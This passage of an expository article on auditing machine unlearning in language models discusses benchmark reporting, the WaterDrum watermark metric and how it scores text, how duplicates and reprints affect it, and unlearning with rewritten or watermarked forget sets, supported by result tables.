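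This remedy is risky for semantic duplicates, since B's report would be among the first texts to lose protection. Liu, Duan and colleagues recommend checking the affected rows carefully, but the two measures they report, accuracy on separate test data and the membership AUC, do not show what happened to those rows. Some of the results also need correction. The new method's accuracy on the eye data is 99.57 per cent in one setting where no other model exceeds 67 per cent. For one experiment on income data, the same gap of 0.042 is listed for the new method in one table and for RMU in another.

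### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark should first publish the distribution of similarities between each forgotten text and its closest retained text. This is much more informative than an assurance that no pair exceeds a threshold, like the one given for the benchmark of scientific claims. Researchers can also use the distribution to report results separately for forgotten texts with and without a close match in the retain set. This is easy with the WaterDrum datasets because they include added duplicates.

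Evaluations should report scores on the nearest retained neighbours separately from the retain-set average. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the neighbours need not be chosen perfectly. When they mislabelled a random 20 per cent of the adjacent images as remote, their method still achieved 93.93 per cent accuracy on the adjacent set. For text, evaluators could find the neighbours with Spiesberger and colleagues' method, which combines a similarity search with a language model as judge.

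Both the forget-set score and the neighbour score need a reference value from the retrained model, preferably from several training runs. In a small benchmark, this model can be trained from scratch. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes two models with a billion parameters each, one trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and the other on the web text alone. The second model's score on questions about the books includes what it learned from web pages that discuss them. A reference based only on fine-tuning cannot separate this knowledge from what the general model already knew.

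## Watermarks as a way to trace one owner's text

A text watermark adds a statistical pattern to the choice of words in all of agency A's reports, which makes them traceable to A much as an unusual misspelling would. Readers do not notice the pattern, but anyone with A's secret key can detect it. If B uses a different key, the two match reports can have the same meaning and still leave different patterns in what the model writes. A model that never trained on text with A's pattern should not produce it, so the score after perfect unlearning should be zero, and A would not need a retrained model to know that.

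Lu and colleagues' metric, WaterDrum, is based on this idea. It marks text with Waterfall, a method that Lau, Niu and colleagues (2024) designed to help writers detect plagiarism and unauthorised training.

### From the key to the score

The procedure has five steps:

1. A asks a language model to paraphrase its report. Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a higher score makes a token more likely.
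2. Software shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on A's key and the last few tokens written. The order changes at every step, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
3. The software adds a wave to the scores along this order, which raises some tokens and lowers others. If "penalty" and "spot kick" would both fit, the model becomes more likely to choose whichever the wave has raised.
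4. A publishes the paraphrase, and the company trains its model on it.
5. A prompts the company's model with the opening of the report or a question about it. For each token of the reply, A reproduces the shuffled order and notes the token's position. A then checks whether the positions follow the wave.

In symbols, with φ(j) for the height of the wave at position j and c(j) for the share of tokens found there, the score is

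q = Σ c(j) φ(j) ÷ ‖φ‖.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the wave has heights 1, 0, −1 and 0. In a marked text, 40 per cent of the tokens might fall in the first position, 10 per cent in the third and 25 per cent in each of the others. Weighting each share by its height gives a sum of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and dividing by the wave's length as a vector, √2, gives a score of 0.21.

A wrong key produces different shuffles, so the tokens that the wave raised land in all four positions about equally often. The sum is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Unmarked text gives about zero with any key, for the same reason.

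Chance keeps the result from being exactly zero. If the positions are random and independent, the sum for 100 tokens typically differs from zero by about 0.07, so 0.30 stands out. A model that had learned the pattern weakly might reach 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from chance in one 100-token reply. Over 100 such replies, the typical difference falls to 0.007, and 0.03 becomes easy to detect.

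Lau and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on watermarked arXiv abstracts, with 4,000 abstracts and a separate key for each owner. The test for an owner's watermark reached an AUROC of 1.0 with about 100 queries, even when 100 owners had contributed text. They expected the watermark to survive training because language models reuse many short word sequences from their training data.

### Results with added duplicates

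Lu and colleagues gave each of the 20 owners in their arXiv dataset a key and repeated their tests of separability and calibration. When they added duplicates of the forgotten abstracts, they assigned the duplicates to another owner with a different key. They did the same with TOFU, using one key for the forget set and another for the retain set. The R² values below do not use a reference value from a retrained model.

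| Duplicates in the retain set | AUROC, arXiv | R², arXiv | AUROC, TOFU | R², TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| Semantic | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.954 | 0.947 |
| Exact | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.926 | 0.889 |

Duplicates hardly affect the watermark score. Its calibration is more impressive, since ROUGE and the other output-based metrics were poorly calibrated on the same tasks without a reference value. The score also stayed well calibrated when Lu and colleagues chose the forgotten abstracts at random instead of in a fixed order (R² of 0.960). The test worked on fairly short replies, recognising half of the marked ones from 13 tokens and 90 per cent from 59 at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

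Other watermarks worked less well for the same purpose. KGW splits the vocabulary into two lists at each step and favours one of them, while Synth-ID and EXP-edit change how the model draws its next token.

| Marking method | AUROC | R² | Time to test one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.015 seconds |
| Adapted KGW | 0.871 | 0.996 | 0.336 seconds |
| Adapted EXP-edit | 0.789 | −17.1 | 165.5 seconds |
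| Adapted Synth-ID | 0.549 | −17.0 | 0.386 seconds |

The comparison is a little unfair to the last three, which were designed to let one AI company recognise its own model's output and had to be modified to handle many owners. Lu and colleagues also used a different paraphrasing model for Synth-ID, so its near-random AUROC may not be entirely due to the watermark. KGW has the best calibration of the four but separates individual texts less well, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its not being designed for overlapping marks. Averaging probably also helps KGW's calibration, because noise in individual abstracts' scores largely cancels out over 400 abstracts.

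### How much of this is due to rewording

Waterfall rewords each copy separately, so the watermark score was never tested on separating identical texts, even with "exact duplicates". The task was also easier for ROUGE on the marked data.

Rewording alone separated the two owners' texts at least as well as the watermark did. With exact duplicates, its AUROC equalled the watermark's on TOFU and was 0.02 higher on the abstracts. Without duplicates, it was higher on both, at 0.980 against 0.928 on TOFU and 0.983 against 0.965 on the abstracts. The watermark's secret signal evidently added nothing to separability in these experiments.

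Unlike ROUGE, the watermark signal has a known zero point that indicates complete removal. On the marked TOFU data, the R² of ROUGE without a reference value was 0.511 with no duplicates, −16.3 with semantic duplicates and −7.6 with exact ones. On the marked abstracts it was mediocre, between 0.68 and 0.77. If ROUGE rises linearly, the values for exact duplicates imply that the retrained model scores about 63 per cent as high as the original on TOFU and 22 per cent as high on the abstracts. Without the retrained model, an owner who saw either figure could not tell that it meant complete removal.

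### When someone reposts the marked text

News agencies sell their reports to other outlets, which often print them unchanged. Suppose a local newspaper reprints A's marked report word for word and the reprint stays in the retain set. The retrained model then learns A's pattern from the newspaper. A tests the model, gets a score well above zero and concludes that the company has not removed its report.

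This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues always gave the duplicate its own mark, but it follows from how the test works. The score depends only on word sequences, not on who supplied the text, and Lau and colleagues showed that a model picks up these sequences from marked text in its training data. If every forgotten report had such a reprint, the watermark score would probably start high and rise little, as ROUGE did with unmarked exact copies.

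Rewritten copies could cause a weaker version of the problem. Lau and colleagues designed the mark to survive rewording by plagiarists. On news articles, the AUROC for detecting it was 0.992 before any rewriting, 0.951 after translation into Spanish and back, and 0.881 after paraphrasing by another language model. An outlet that used a chatbot to reword A's report would pass on some of A's pattern. But Lau and colleagues tested the rewritten articles rather than a model trained on them, and they used a watermark strength of 6, while Lu and colleagues used 2, so the effect on WaterDrum may be small.

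B's report doesn't cause this problem if B's own reporter wrote it. The watermark distinguishes texts that people wrote or marked independently, even when they state all the same facts, but it doesn't distinguish a text from its copies.

A third party with access to A's key and the retain set could search for the copies before testing the model. Lu and colleagues checked 1,000 replies in about 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a million texts of similar length would take about 50 minutes. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, up to 10,000 of those texts would be flagged wrongly, so the searcher would have to compare the wording of the flagged texts with A's reports.

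### What the mark costs and what it misses

The owner has to mark a text before the company trains on it. Lu and colleagues suggest that owners of older texts could demand that the company train its next model on a marked version, and they expect marking to become common. Neither helps an owner check whether a company has deleted an unmarked text from an existing model.

Paraphrasing may also change the facts. Lu and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their marked texts and that they left out the checks a real user would need. A news agency could hardly publish a marked article without having an editor check every score and name. At a watermark strength of 6, the news articles marked by Lau and colleagues had an average STS score of 0.887 with their originals. The match reports by Reuters and The Straits Times score 0.90 with the same encoder, so a marked article could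 be about as far from its original as a competitor's report is. A weaker mark changes the text less but is harder to detect.

The method rewords the text it marks, so some owners cannot use it. Lau and colleagues rule out texts whose wording must not change, such as a national anthem, as well as messages of only a few tokens. Poems are also difficult because much of their value lies in their style.

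Even a perfectly reliable watermark would show only how the model writes. If a user asks who scored and the model replies "Silva", the answer is too short to contain a measurable pattern. A company could also train its model on an unmarked paraphrase of A's report, which would probably weaken the pattern and leave the content in place. A low score therefore doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed, and a model that could no longer write sentences would also score near zero.

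Lu and colleagues tested one form of cheating, in which the company keeps the original model and replaces suspicious replies with text from another source. Without A's key, the company has to use the replies' similarity to the forgotten texts to guess which ones contain the pattern. It had to replace about 70 per cent of the replies to a set of related queries to lower the score to 0.2, where the original model's score is 1. Replacing that many would be conspicuous if ordinary users asked the same things. Adding the company's own watermark on top reduced the AUROC only from 0.964 to between 0.923 and 0.955.

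*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) criticizes watermarking in general, citing attacks that remove watermarks or steal their keys. It argues that watermarks can complement proof of what happened during training but cannot replace it.

### A verdict on unlearning algorithms

A watermark score can be computed for each owner, so it can also show how an algorithm affects the retained texts. Lu and colleagues applied four algorithms to their marked abstracts and compared the scores on the forget and retain sets with those of the retrained model, but none of the algorithms came close to matching it.

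Task vectors and gradient ascent with a KL term both removed the forget set's pattern very well, but they also removed much of the retain set's. SCRUB and plain further training on the retain set kept some of the retain set's pattern but removed the forget set's poorly. The results were similar when three or five of the 20 owners asked for deletion, and when the retain set included the separately marked duplicates. In that last case, task vectors and gradient ascent also removed much of the duplicates' influence, which is the over-forgetting that B would object to.

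If both scores fall, the algorithm may have removed what the model learned from both sets, or it may have damaged the model's writing in general. Checking the replies' fluency would help to distinguish the two.

### Unlearning with rewritten or marked text

An owner may no longer have the exact text the company trained on, or may supply a watermarked version of it. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning still works with such substitutes. They masked 30 per cent of the tokens, had the target model rewrite each text, or added a KGW or Synth-ID watermark during the rewriting. They then ran RMU on WMDP's biology material and NPO on MUSE's Harry Potter novels. All figures are percentages or scores on MUSE's scale of 0 to 100, except PrivLeak, for which zero is ideal.

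| Text used for unlearning | WMDP accuracy | KnowMem, novels | KnowMem, retained text | PrivLeak, novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Unchanged | 32.3 | 1.2 | 57.2 | −42.1 |
| Masked | 33.8 | 0.3 | 55.3 | −49.4 |
| Rewritten | 31.4 | 0.0 | 50.7 | −53.4 |
| KGW watermark | 31.3 | 1.0 | 56.9 | −53.5 |
| Synth-ID watermark | 32.2 | 1.1 | 56.4 | −48.7 |

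On the two measures of knowledge, the substitutes worked about as well as the unchanged text. The models also failed on mostly the same WMDP questions, with more than 93 per cent overlap. Wang and colleagues say this is because rewording keeps most of the important terms. When they made the KGW watermark much stronger, the marked text became garbled ("Peptids is like very important for signal thing") and accuracy after RMU fell only to 37.6 per cent.

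With rewritten or KGW-marked text, PrivLeak moved only about 4 points from the original model's −57.5, although Wang and colleagues describe the privacy leakage as strongly suppressed. Even with unchanged text, it stayed far outside the 5-point margin that MUSE accepts. A membership test could still detect that the novels were training data after the model had stopped answering questions about them.

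The original models had trained on unmarked text, so the experiment does not show whether unlearning removes a watermark. But if NPO makes a model forget the novels just as thoroughly from a paraphrase, that suggests NPO acts on their content and will probably also remove what the model learned from a retained paraphrase. MUSE's results for NPO on these novels are consistent with this.

### Other ways to trace a text

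*Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) recommends a separate watermark for each owner as a possible way to verify unlearning without a retrained model. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) adds a proven limit on the false positive rate when an owner tests whether a company trained on a marked dataset. That limit would help an owner who wants to accuse a company in court. It would not settle the case of the reprinted report, where the model did train on marked text, but not on A's own copy.

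An auditor with access to the model's internals can instead estimate how much information about the deleted data remains in its representations, as *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) does. This method doesn't require marking the text in advance, and it doesn't depend on how the model phrases its answers. But B's report would presumably leave much of the same information in the representations, so the auditor would still need to know how much a retrained model contains.

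*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that even a company that retrains from scratch cannot use the model alone to prove to an outsider that it did so, and that developers must build the evidence into the unlearning process. Its method improved performance on TOFU's retain set but slightly reduced it on MUSE, where the forget and retain sets share words and names.
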